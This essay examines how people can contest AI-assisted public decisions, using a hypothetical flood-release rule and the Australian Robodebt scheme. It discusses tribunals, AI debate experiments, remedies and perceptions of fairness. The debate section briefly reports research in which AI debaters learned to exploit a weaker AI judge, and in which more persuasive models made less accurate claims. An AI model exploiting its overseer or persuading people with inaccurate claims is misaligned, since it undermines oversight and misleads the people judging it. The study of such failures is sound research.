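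The authority might try to move disputes into the last row, for example by calling a doubtful rainfall assumption a policy choice. The tribunal should decide for itself which row a dispute belongs in.

### Judges, experts or citizens

Judges know how to run a fair hearing, interpret a statute and write reasons that others can rely on, but they may put too much trust in confident-sounding output from a machine or an expert, as the defence lawyers in Jin and Salehi's interviews complained. A panel of hydrologists would notice a bad rainfall assumption much sooner than judges would. However, hydrologists tend to share assumptions with the people whose work they are judging, and their training gives them no special authority to decide how much harm people in the valley should bear for the rest of the basin.

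Citizens drawn by lot have the same standing as anyone else to answer that last question, and neither side can choose them for their views. They need time and help with the evidence, which is expensive. The UK government recently dropped wider plans to restrict juries, but according to Law360's *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases*, it still wants judges to sit alone in long and complex fraud cases, citing the burden on jurors.

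The best panel also depends on what the hearing is for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes contestation's value in correcting errors from its value in respecting people's dignity. A panel of experts might find the most errors, but people who want to be heard may care more about having members who know what it is like to have a flooded cellar.

Mixed panels combine some of these strengths. In the Swedish courts that hear water and environmental disputes, legally trained judges sit with technical judges. For the flood rule, a judge could run the hearing, two independent experts could report on the model, and citizens from the whole basin could decide whether the burden on the valley is acceptable.

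### Why a human reviewer is a weak safeguard

Many laws and policies rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Such oversight can make things worse by reassuring the public about a system that nobody is effectively checking. Green wants agencies to adopt a system only after showing evidence that people can oversee it properly.

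Later studies give him a good deal of support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced ones. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Brodeur's teams fit the same pattern, since they found fewer major errors with ChatGPT than without it.

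People do not always trust machines more than they trust each other, though. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The problem may therefore be reliance on advice in general. None of these studies tested tribunal members with weeks to consider a case and lawyers pointing out weaknesses, so a tribunal might do better.

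For a decision about one person, panel members could also write down a provisional view of the file before they see the system's recommendation. They can't do this for a flood rule, because nobody on the panel could work out unaided what a good rule would look like, so they need somebody to show them where the analysis might be wrong.

### Science courts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed that experts argue scientific disputes in public, in what became known as a science court. Scientists on opposite sides would present evidence and question each other, and scientists from neighbouring fields would judge. The court would rule only on facts and publish its findings, leaving the political choice to elected officials. Kantrowitz thought advocates should not also be judges, as they often are on expert committees, where the people who know most have usually taken a side.

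The proposal attracted a lot of interest in the 1970s, but no government set up a permanent science court. Many critics doubted that a court could separate facts from values. With the flood rule, for example, an expert can estimate the probability that the eleven-million-euro gain is real, but whether 60% is enough for the authority to double the valley's risk depends on how bad it would be to harm the valley for nothing.

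Pamuk, who criticised technical explanations of AI models, revised the idea in her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021). In her version, experts still argue against each other, but a jury of citizens decides, and it considers a policy question with the value judgments left in. The experts' disagreement shows citizens which assumptions matter, including ones that experts who agreed with each other would never mention.

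Cross-examination would suit the valley's case. If the authority's hydrologist says that no rule can spare the valley, the residents' hydrologist can ask how long the system searched and under what constraints. But adversaries have reasons to exaggerate. A panel may hear two confident experts and conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced, even when 95 in 100 hydrologists agree with one of them. The independent experts should therefore tell the panel how common each view is in their profession.

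### Debate between AI systems

If few people can examine the flood model, AI systems could argue over it instead. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so a judge who could not find a flaw herself would recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out.

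Early tests of debate gave some encouragement. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and found that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Both experiments used systems that are now old, and the answers to the questions about the story were in its text, while no text contains the answer to what will happen in the valley.

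Two later experiments resemble a public dispute more closely because the judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 to judge factual claims about it. In 448 sessions two AI systems debated the claim, and in another 448 a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

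| Experiment | What the judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, groups | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments and a single adviser did not, so a tribunal should not rely on one AI system to explain the case. But after debate the judges were right only 57.6% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and they improved partly because so many had started out wrong. The percentages fit groups of about 90 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and a single adviser could easily be chance. In Rahman's experiment,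 the overall gap was statistically significant, but the gap among sceptics alone was not.

Several judges do better than one. Voting raised the groups' accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points, but discussion among people after the debate did not improve it (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Forcing AI judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the AI judges were all copies of one model, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while the opposite happened in mixed panels. A tribunal could therefore have its members vote privately before they talk. They would still have to discuss the case to produce reasons, which the experiments did not require.

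The gain from voting is also limited. If seven people are each right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 66% of the time. But members of a tribunal all hear the same advocates, so a misleading argument that fools one of them will probably fool others, which would reduce the gain.

Replacing human judges with AI judges looks unwise for now. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. Accuracy changed little for most other models. Carro and colleagues also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

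### The better case or the better advocate

A debater that can exploit a judge's weaknesses may win with a bad case. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A water authority with such a system would have a better advocate than any the valley could hire.

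This does not show that AI persuades people of falsehoods more easily than of truths, since someone can donate to a good cause after hearing an accurate argument. But an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

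The debate experiments probably overstate how well lay judges would do in a real dispute, because both sides used the same model and had the same number of words. If a panel chose the sound case 75% of the time when the sound side had the better advocate, and 45% of the time when the weak side did, an experiment that gave each side the better advocate equally often would report 60% accuracy. But if the authority always had the better advocate, its sound decisions would survive 75% of the time, while residents with a sound challenge would win only 45% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured these two rates for a dispute over public policy, and the second matters more to the valley's residents.

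A lay judge seems to follow the better case somewhat more often than not when the advocates are equally matched. If one advocate is more skilled, the evidence on persuasion gives reason to fear that she would follow that advocate even when the other has the better case. Rules that equalise the two sides are therefore more useful than advice to jurors to be careful. Such rules could give both sides the same AI system and computing budget, and require them to submit arguments in writing and answer each other point by point.

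Turning arguments into tests would help even more. In Khan's experiment, the debaters could quote the hidden story, and the judges could see whether a quotation was genuine. The flood hearing could work similarly. If the authority's system estimates that sparing the valley would cost the basin five million euros and the residents' system estimates one million, the judge can have an independent expert run the residents' rule. An eloquent advocate cannot change the result, although the two sides can still argue about whether the model is right. The main purpose of the debate is then to find the few points worth testing.

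### When more people object than a forum can hear

AI can also overwhelm a forum by making objections so easy to write. There is little evidence yet on how many appeals AI systems have drafted or how much those appeals have slowed tribunals. An older case suggests what could happen to consultations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet access. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted using software.

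Individual filings can waste time as well. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in England dealt with a housing challenge that had cited five nonexistent cases, and warned lawyers to check research they do with AI. Courts have little time to spare. The Victims' Commissioner's *Written submission to the Public Bill Committee* (2026) puts the backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, at more than 80,000 cases, with some hearings as far away as 2030. AI filings could lengthen similar backlogs, though they did not cause this one.

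A forum with too many cases has to choose which to hear. A tribunal might receive 2,000 appeals a year, 400 of them sound, and be able to hear only 1,000. If it chose by lottery, it would turn away about 200 sound appeals. A screening system that kept 90% of the sound ones would turn away only 40, but those mistakes might fall entirely on the 100 people who wrote their sound appeals without help. These people would face a 40% chance of exclusion, slightly better than the lottery's 50%, while everyone else with a sound appeal would be heard.

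Other ways of reducing a tribunal's workload also disadvantage some people. A fee deters poor people as well as people with careless appeals, and giving priority to appeals over large sums favours owners of expensive property, such as a business park. A tribunal could instead closely review a random sample of the appeals it has screened out, publish how many had merit, and let anyone whose appeal was rejected by a machine ask for a person to read it.

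Screening also requires judgement about what matters. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced in July 2026 that the UK government would legislate to let police use AI to review evidence, since the average fraud case now involves more than four million documents. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that a system told to look for evidence that someone knew of a fraud may find every message containing the word "scheme" and miss a harmless-looking email that helps the defence. The Post Office failed to hand over what it knew about Horizon's bugs. In a similar case in future, software might never mark such bug reports as relevant, so neither side would know they existed.

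Large numbers of challenges are less of a problem when people challenge a general policy. If all 4,000 residents send the tribunal an AI-written letter objecting that the rule gives their losses too little weight, they have raised one objection, and the tribunal can hear it once through a lead case. The number of letters shouldn't affect the decision, because a downstream town could generate 40,000 overnight. Somebody still has to find any letter that raises a different point, such as the one about the blocked culvert. AI could sort the letters into groups, but a person should read those that fit no group and a random selection of the rest.

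## Building decisions so that a challenge can change them

Whether a tribunal's ruling has any effect depends largely on choices the water authority made before anyone objected. Suppose the tribunal agrees with the valley's residents and orders the authority to replace the flood rule. The authority might answer that its contract with the AI supplier allows no changes for three years, and that nobody can operate the old release system anymore. The residents would then have won their case without reducing their flood risk.

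### Features and practices of a contestable system

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed 19 papers and drew from them five features that a contestable AI system should have. The right-hand column applies them to the basin:

| Feature | What it requires of a public body | In the basin |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as fixed constraints or an outside system that flags disagreements | Software blocks any gate movement above a legal maximum |
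| Interactive control | Staff can correct or override an output, or add facts it missed | A duty engineer can close the valley's gates |
| Explanations | A record of the inputs, model version and rules behind each decision, with reasons why it is a good one | The authority logs every gate opening and publishes the rule's aim |
| Human review on request | A clear and affordable way to reach a person who has the power to change the decision | Residents can ask for a new search |
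| Tools for outside scrutiny | Documents showing how people built the system, how well it performs and how it affects groups | The residents' hydrologist can run the model |

The researchers add six practices, which mostly concern when a public body does this work. Before ordering a system, it should estimate who could be harmed and make contestability a condition of accepting delivery, so that it can reject a system whose decisions nobody can appeal. While the designers are still choosing data and models, the people the system will affect should have more than one chance to dispute those choices, because a single consultation easily becomes "participation theater". The developers then need enough time and money for several rounds of testing and changes.

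After launch, the public body should monitor results for individuals and whole communities, and treat appeals as evidence about the system. Throughout the process, it should train staff and inform the public about what the system can and cannot do. It should also give outsiders such as regulators and civic groups a permanent supervising role, with a trusted intermediary to examine anything that has to stay secret.

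This checklist is useful, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Many of the 19 papers propose measures that no one had tried, and Alfrink and colleagues say they did not validate the framework. They also warn that designers may use appeal procedures to excuse careless work.

The framework gives the least detail about what happens after someone wins a challenge. It includes a right to a new decision, compensation or reversal, but a public body could grant any of these to one person and still treat the next person exactly as before. The researchers recognise that current appeal procedures handle decisions one at a time, and they want groups to be able to act together.

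### What Amsterdam's officials thought would go wrong

A year later the researchers consulted some of the people who would have to run such a system. Amsterdam already uses camera cars that read number plates to find drivers who have not paid for parking. A person looks at the photographs before the city issues a fine, and the car's owner can view the photographs online and appeal within six weeks.

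For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues worked with a filmmaker on a two-minute film about an imagined car that uses cameras to detect rubbish in the streets. In the film, people avoid public places because they feel watched, the system mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date, so real rubbish piles up. Residents get an explanation, contact the city, argue their case with an official and agree on what to do. The city then labels the cars, deletes personal data, has a person check the images and updates the model.

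The researchers showed the film to 17 of the city's civil servants who work with AI and sorted their responses into 13 challenges under three themes.

The first theme was participation. Citizens may not know that an algorithm affected them, and some wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded people's faces. Officials get confused too. One described colleagues who took a score of 0.8, which measured how closely a model outlines objects, to mean that the model was right 80% of the time. Several officials worried about "reporting inequality", where affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and get unfairly good service. The city hoped that camera cars would correct this, but if it adjusted the system whenever somebody complained, the same neighbourhoods could regain their advantage.

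The second theme was the place of these systems in a democracy. Many of the officials thought that elected politicians should decide whether and how to use AI. But politicians often lack the knowledge to debate it, and the developers who have that knowledge do not answer to voters. When a new city government changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the software that carries it out, so a voter can help change the policy and still receive decisions based on the old one.

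The third theme was the city's capacity to respond. A fragmented organisation often fails to act on the complaints it receives. Moving a successful pilot into daily use can take three to five years. Supplier contracts typically run for three years, and if the city learns mid-contract that it should have asked for more transparency, it has to wait for the next tender. The water authority could avoid that problem by requiring the supplier, in its contract, to repeat the search under new constraints, at an agreed price, whenever a forum orders it.

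These are the first impressions of officials in one well-organised city, and 10 of the 17 worked in innovation and research, where they mostly dealt with pilot projects. The researchers interviewed no citizens. Still, officials have little reason to exaggerate their own employer's weaknesses.

Alfrink and colleagues used the interviews to build a model with five "loops". Through three of them, citizens can appeal against a decision, take part in developing a system, and take part in making policy. The other two carry patterns found across appeals back to developers and policy-makers. Amsterdam put most of its effort into individual appeals and participation in development. A government that allows individual appeals but lacks the last two loops can lose case after case without learning anything, as happened in Australia.

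### How Robodebt survived its defeats

Robodebt, the Australian program that matched welfare payments against tax returns, relied on a simple calculation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The system divided a person's annual pay, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with what she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency inferred that she had hidden income and asked her to prove otherwise. If she could not, it demanded the money back.

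Someone might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly pay of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report 1,000 dollars in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she would get a demand for 6,500 dollars when she owed nothing.

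Lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. A pilot began that year, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism.

The administrative tribunal that heard appeals questioned the legal basis of averaging in a series of decisions from 2016, as the minister Shorten told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. But each decision settled only its own case. According to The Canberra Times, the agency did not appeal against the 2017 rulings of Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, or against similar later rulings. It rejected their reasoning and went on averaging. An appeal would have moved the cases to the tribunal's second tier and made them public, so the government also avoided publicity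 by not appealing.

Even the official who ran the agency's appeals branch had not read the key ruling. The New Daily (2023) reported that she told the later inquiry her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Her staff had other work, but someone only needed to note why the agency had lost each case and count how often each reason came up.

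The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the whole scheme in 2017. The agency had paused the scheme that January to make improvements, and resumed it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it was operating consistently with the law. The Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for ministers. The Commission found on the balance of probabilities that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but did not refer them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

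The scheme ended quickly once the legal question reached the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. By then it had raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, by Mortgage Business's figures, and collected over 750 million dollars of that.

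The tribunal had given much the same answer years earlier, but the agency could limit a tribunal ruling to a single case. It could not do that with advice from the Solicitor-General or a class action on behalf of everyone affected.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that averaging as the agency used it was neither accurate nor lawful. It examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not. One of its 57 recommendations was a legal duty on agencies to do their best to help the Ombudsman. It also proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published business rules and a body to audit them. In March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for such a framework.

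### How far a remedy should reach

The tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but that remedy was far too small for a fault in the method. Remedies differ in how many people they reach, and each depends on something the public body must already have in place:

| Remedy | When it is enough | What the public body needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one case | A fact in one file is wrong | Staff who can override the system |
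| Reopen all similar cases | The same fault affected other people | Records that let staff find those people |
| Change the model | The aim is sound but the data or forecasts are bad | A contract and a budget for repeating the analysis |
| Change the policy's aims | The system did what officials asked, but they asked for the wrong thing | A route to whoever sets the aims, often a legislature |
| Withdraw the policy | It is unlawful, or no version of it does more good than harm | Something workable to return to |

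A remedy can also be too large. If the register of houses in the valley is incomplete, the authority should survey the houses and run the analysis again. Withdrawing the rule at once would cost the basin ten million euros a year over a fault that might not matter. But if the authority was wrong to count only total damage, a better survey will make the analysis more accurate without correcting the injustice.

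Reopening similar cases can hurt people who never complained. If a welfare agency finds that its system underpaid some claimants and overpaid others, it should make up the underpayments. Demanding the overpayments back would punish people for the agency's mistake and make claimants reluctant to support anyone's appeal.

### One win should trigger a review of the whole scheme

Robodebt suggests a rule for faults that do not depend on the facts of one person's case. When a forum finds such a fault, the agency must either appeal in public or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position, and must do so within a fixed time, such as 60 days. In the meantime, it should stop making new decisions in the disputed way, unless stopping would do serious harm.

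Individual appeals would have been far too slow to correct these errors. Even if the tribunal had dropped all its other work and kept up its pace of 13,000 decisions a year, it would have needed about 29 years to hear the cases of all 381,000 people from whom the government wrongly took money.

The Royal Commission recommended that the agency have a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal publish first-instance decisions of that kind. These measures would make it much harder for senior officials to say they did not know about these decisions, but would not by themselves force them to act.

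Australia has since replaced the tribunal, and the new one has a Guidance and Appeals Panel for cases with wider significance. Other tribunal members must consider the panel's decisions in similar cases, although they need not follow them. One case can therefore lead to general guidance. But as the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* explains, people in social security cases cannot apply to the panel, and only the tribunal's president can send their case there.

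An agency could also avoid the rule by settling every case it expects to lose. Carney has warned that the department could use settlement to keep adverse rulings from the public. According to the Council's figures, 30% of second-tier social security cases in 2023–24, the old tribunal's last full year, ended in a settlement and another 20% in an agreed change to the decision. A trigger that counted only rulings would miss all of these agreements, though most were probably sensible and spared people a hearing. The agency should therefore have to record why it agreed each time and publish the totals.

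The number of appeals an agency loses can suggest a general fault even when no single ruling identifies one. If an agency usually loses 10% of appeals against a certain kind of decision and then loses 12 out of 50, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about three times in a thousand. That should be enough to start an inquiry, though not to cancel anything. Because wealthier people appeal more, the inquiry should also look at a random sample of cases in which nobody appealed. Otherwise the agency will mostly fix the faults that affect people who complain, as Amsterdam's officials feared.

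The main objection to the rule is that tribunals make mistakes, and one mistaken member could overturn a sound policy for everyone, so the agency must be free to appeal. The rule may also make agencies fight individual cases harder, since each one puts the whole scheme at risk. A forum can soften this effect by ordering the agency to pay both sides' costs when it appeals to protect a scheme rather than because of anything the claimant did.

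### Suspending the policy or compensating the losers

Somebody has to bear the risk until a hearing ends. If the authority suspends the flood rule for 18 months and the analysis turns out to be right, the basin forgoes 15 million euros of net benefit. If the rule stays in force instead, compensating the valley for those 18 months costs 1.5 million. The towns that gain could pay all of it and still be 15 million better off, because the rule reduces their damage by 16.5 million.

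This comparison favours compensation heavily, but it assumes that the authority is right, which the hearing has to decide. Suppose the tribunal thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule saves ten million euros a year and a 40% chance that it makes total damage worse. Keeping the rule still has the better expected result unless it would add more than 15 million euros of damage a year in the bad case. The tribunal should therefore ask early on how bad the rule could be, even if it cannot yet say whether the rule is good.

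The 1.5 million euros come to 375 per resident, which is fair payment for the extra risk but would cover little of the damage from a flood in the valley, about 5,000 euros per person. The authority could instead promise to pay for all the damage if the valley floods during the hearing. With a 10% chance of a flood each year and 20 million euros of damage each time, the expected cost over 18 months is three million euros. This is twice as much because it also covers floods that would have happened under the old rule, but residents would not have to argue about which rule caused the flood.

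Compensation is an acceptable substitute for suspension when:

- money can replace what people lose;
- the authority knows whom to pay and pays without making them fight for it;
- the hearing continues, so that the authority is not simply buying the right to ignore the objection.

Robodebt failed the first condition. The government could refund the money it took, but it could not undo the years people spent under a false accusation, and several people took their own lives while the agency was pursuing them. SBS reported that the Royal Commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and suggested higher welfare payments instead, while one welfare group insisted that compensation was still necessary.

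Compensation therefore cannot replace suspension when a rule threatens irreversible or bodily harm. If the flood rule made people in the valley more likely to drown, no payment would justify keeping it in force during the hearing. But suspending it might not be right either, because the old rule might put more lives at risk downstream. The authority would then have to look for something safer than either, such as keeping the rule but holding back water from the valley whenever forecasts show a danger to life. If somebody has already found and checked the rule that spares the valley at a total of 41 million euros a year, the authority could use it in the meantime, adding only 1.5 million euros of damage over 18 months.

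Agencies should suspend recovery of disputed individual debts by default because delay costs so little. If a person owes 2,000 dollars and the agency waits a year to collect it, the agency loses 80 dollars at 4% interest. If she owes nothing, collecting the money could leave her unable to pay her rent. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency generally not begin or continue recovery while a person disputes a debt. To do this, staff need a control that pauses the automated letters and calls as well as the entry in the file.

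### Trial periods, expiry dates and a working fallback

A public body can make a policy easier to reverse by adopting it provisionally, using the system on a limited scale or for a limited time before deciding whether to continue. Amsterdam does this carefully, and its pilots get more scrutiny than systems in daily use. But Robodebt also began as a pilot, so calling something a trial does not by itself protect people. Before a trial starts, the public body should publish what result would end it and appoint somebody independent to judge that result.

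Trials work best where results come quickly. A welfare agency could test averaging on 500 files, check the results against payslips and know within months how often it was wrong. A two-year trial of the flood rule would show very little about its effect on the valley, because the valley would probably not flood in that time under either rule. The chance of no flood is 90% under the old rule and 81% under the new one. The trial could still show whether the model predicts river levels correctly.

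An expiry date suits the flood rule better. The rule could lapse after five years unless the authority adopts it again, with new evidence and a new chance for people to object. Renewal does not depend on complaints, and it makes the authority justify keeping the rule. But renewal risks becoming a formality, and an authority that has dismantled every alternative will also tell the forum that it has no choice but to renew.

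Suspension, withdrawal and expiry therefore all depend on a fallback. For Robodebt this was easy, because the agency could stop sending demands based on averages. But a river needs a release rule every day, so the water authority would have to keep the old rule's software running, train new engineers to use it, and practise switching over each year. Suppose this cost 200,000 euros a year, or 2% of the savings from the new rule. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance each year that a forum strikes down the new rule, and that without a fallback the confusion would cause ten million euros of extra damage. The expected cost of having no fallback would then be 500,000 euros a year, so the authority should pay for one even if it expects to win every case.

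The fallback also lets a tribunal judge the new rule on its merits, because the tribunal knows the basin can return to a tested rule within a day. Without a fallback, striking down the new rule would leave the gates with no rule at all, and the tribunal would be tempted to overlook serious faults.

### When a decision should become final

Alfrink and colleagues value conflict as a source of continuous improvement, and they treat the resolution of a dispute over a system's design as provisional. That attitude is good for developers but difficult for people who have to plan. A downstream town may build a school on land that the flood rule keeps dry. If the rule could change at any time, the town would have to build as though there were no rule, and would lose part of the rule's benefit.

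Repeated challenges can also defeat a good policy even if they all fail. If a residents' association, a fishing club and a business park each obtained an 18-month suspension in turn and then lost, the basin would still forgo 45 million euros. An opponent with enough money could cause such delays deliberately.

The authority can limit this by setting one period for all objections to the rule, starting after every household has received the damage figures, and having one forum hear them together. Once the forum has decided a point, nobody should be able to raise it again without new evidence. A later challenge should suspend the rule only if it reveals a danger to life or a fault serious enough to change the result. Evidence that people could not have had earlier, such as a hidden fault in the model or a flood that contradicts its predictions, should always reopen the question. Other objections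 can wait until the rule expires, which is at most five years away, and this makes a strict deadline easier to accept.

A government that wants its own decisions to become final after a few months should also accept a time limit on reopening a citizen's affairs. Robodebt reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, and people had to find proof of wages from years before. A 2016 law had removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Royal Commission wanted the limit restored, and saw no reason to treat people who had received welfare differently from other debtors.

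## Whether a right of appeal makes people accept a decision

Once the deadline for challenging a decision passes, people who lost have to live with the result. Whether they accept it willingly depends largely on perceived legitimacy, their belief that the decision is rightful. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what produces that belief, at first with human decision makers and more recently with algorithms.

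### Why a fair hearing matters to people who lose

In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people want a say in a procedure because it gives them some control over the outcome. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that people also care about a procedure because they infer from it where they stand in the community. An official who listens to people, applies the same rules to everyone and is polite treats them as people who count, even if he then rules against them.

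Tyler asked people in Chicago how fair their dealings with police and courts had been and whether they felt obliged to obey the law. Abiri draws on this research to claim that people accept decisions when they feel they have been heard, treated neutrally and with respect, and given explanations they can understand. They comply because they think an authority acts properly, not only because they gain from it.

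People who win have little reason to examine how the decision was made. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld concluded in 1996 that a procedure's fairness matters most to people who get a bad outcome. The valley's residents would be in that position if the tribunal upheld the flood rule.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tried to separate the wish for influence from the wish to be heard. They let some people give their views before being set a work target, and others only afterwards, when it was too late to change the target. People who spoke too late still thought the procedure fairer than people who had no say, though less fair than people who spoke in time. Influence therefore matters to people, but so does a hearing that cannot change anything. An authority may thus be able to win acceptance by offering such a hearing, which makes acceptance weak evidence that a channel for appeals works.

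### Experiments with algorithmic decisions

People seem to think better of an algorithm when they have control over its results. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee and colleagues (2019) had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People found the division fairer when they could adjust it together, but explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not by itself make the division seem fairer. However, adjusting a result directly is much more than most appeals allow.

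*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which people contested a social media platform's decision through different forms of appeal. None of these made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. One reason may be that many participants objected in their written comments to the aims of moderation or to the use of automation, which an appeal against one decision could not change.

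*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reported a more encouraging result. Each of the 267 participants read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and whether Kim could appeal. In one kind of appeal, Kim could object and add information, which the same system would then consider. In the other, a new person would make a new decision using the original information.

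The right to appeal explained 14% of the variation in ratings of the procedure's fairness that the other factors did not explain, which psychologists would usually call a large effect. Explanations had a similar effect, at 22%, on ratings of the fairness of the information Kim received. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair participants thought the procedure was. Appeals helped about equally whether or not the bank had explained its decision. Participants tended to rate Kim's voice and influence poorly, even in versions with an appeal.

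These participants judged what happened to somebody else. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which hiring system they would want to be judged by. Each made eight choices between two systems with randomly mixed features. The table gives the effect of each feature on the chance that people chose a system:

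| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A person decides after the AI makes suggestions | 28.7 |
| A person decides among applicants the AI lets through | 25.7 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer explains the decision | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |
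| The AI wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people, not 30% | 28.5 |

Applicants valued the appeal more than half as much as they valued cutting the system's mistakes by two-thirds. They valued the bias audit least, perhaps because they cannot use it to change their own rejections.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from appeals, while the two later experiments found a clear one. People may value a right of appeal more when they read about it than when they have to write the appeal. Wang's participants also saw systems side by side, which makes a missing appeal easy to notice, and nobody told them that appealing would take time and might fail. The disagreement about human involvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the bank employee in Yurrita's study only supervised an algorithm, while the humans in Wang's made the decision.

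People also want reviews partly out of self-interest, apart from any concern for dignity. Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, studied the reviews people would want after a bank refused them a loan. According to Wang and colleagues, the type and speed of the review mattered more than the reviewer's identity. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people like human reviewers because they expect a person to be easier to influence than a machine. In their study, people with a stronger desire for control had a stronger preference for human review.

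### Do people value an appeal because it corrects errors?

Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether applicants want an appeal because it reverses mistakes. If they do, they should value it more in a system that makes more mistakes. Instead, they valued it about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points.

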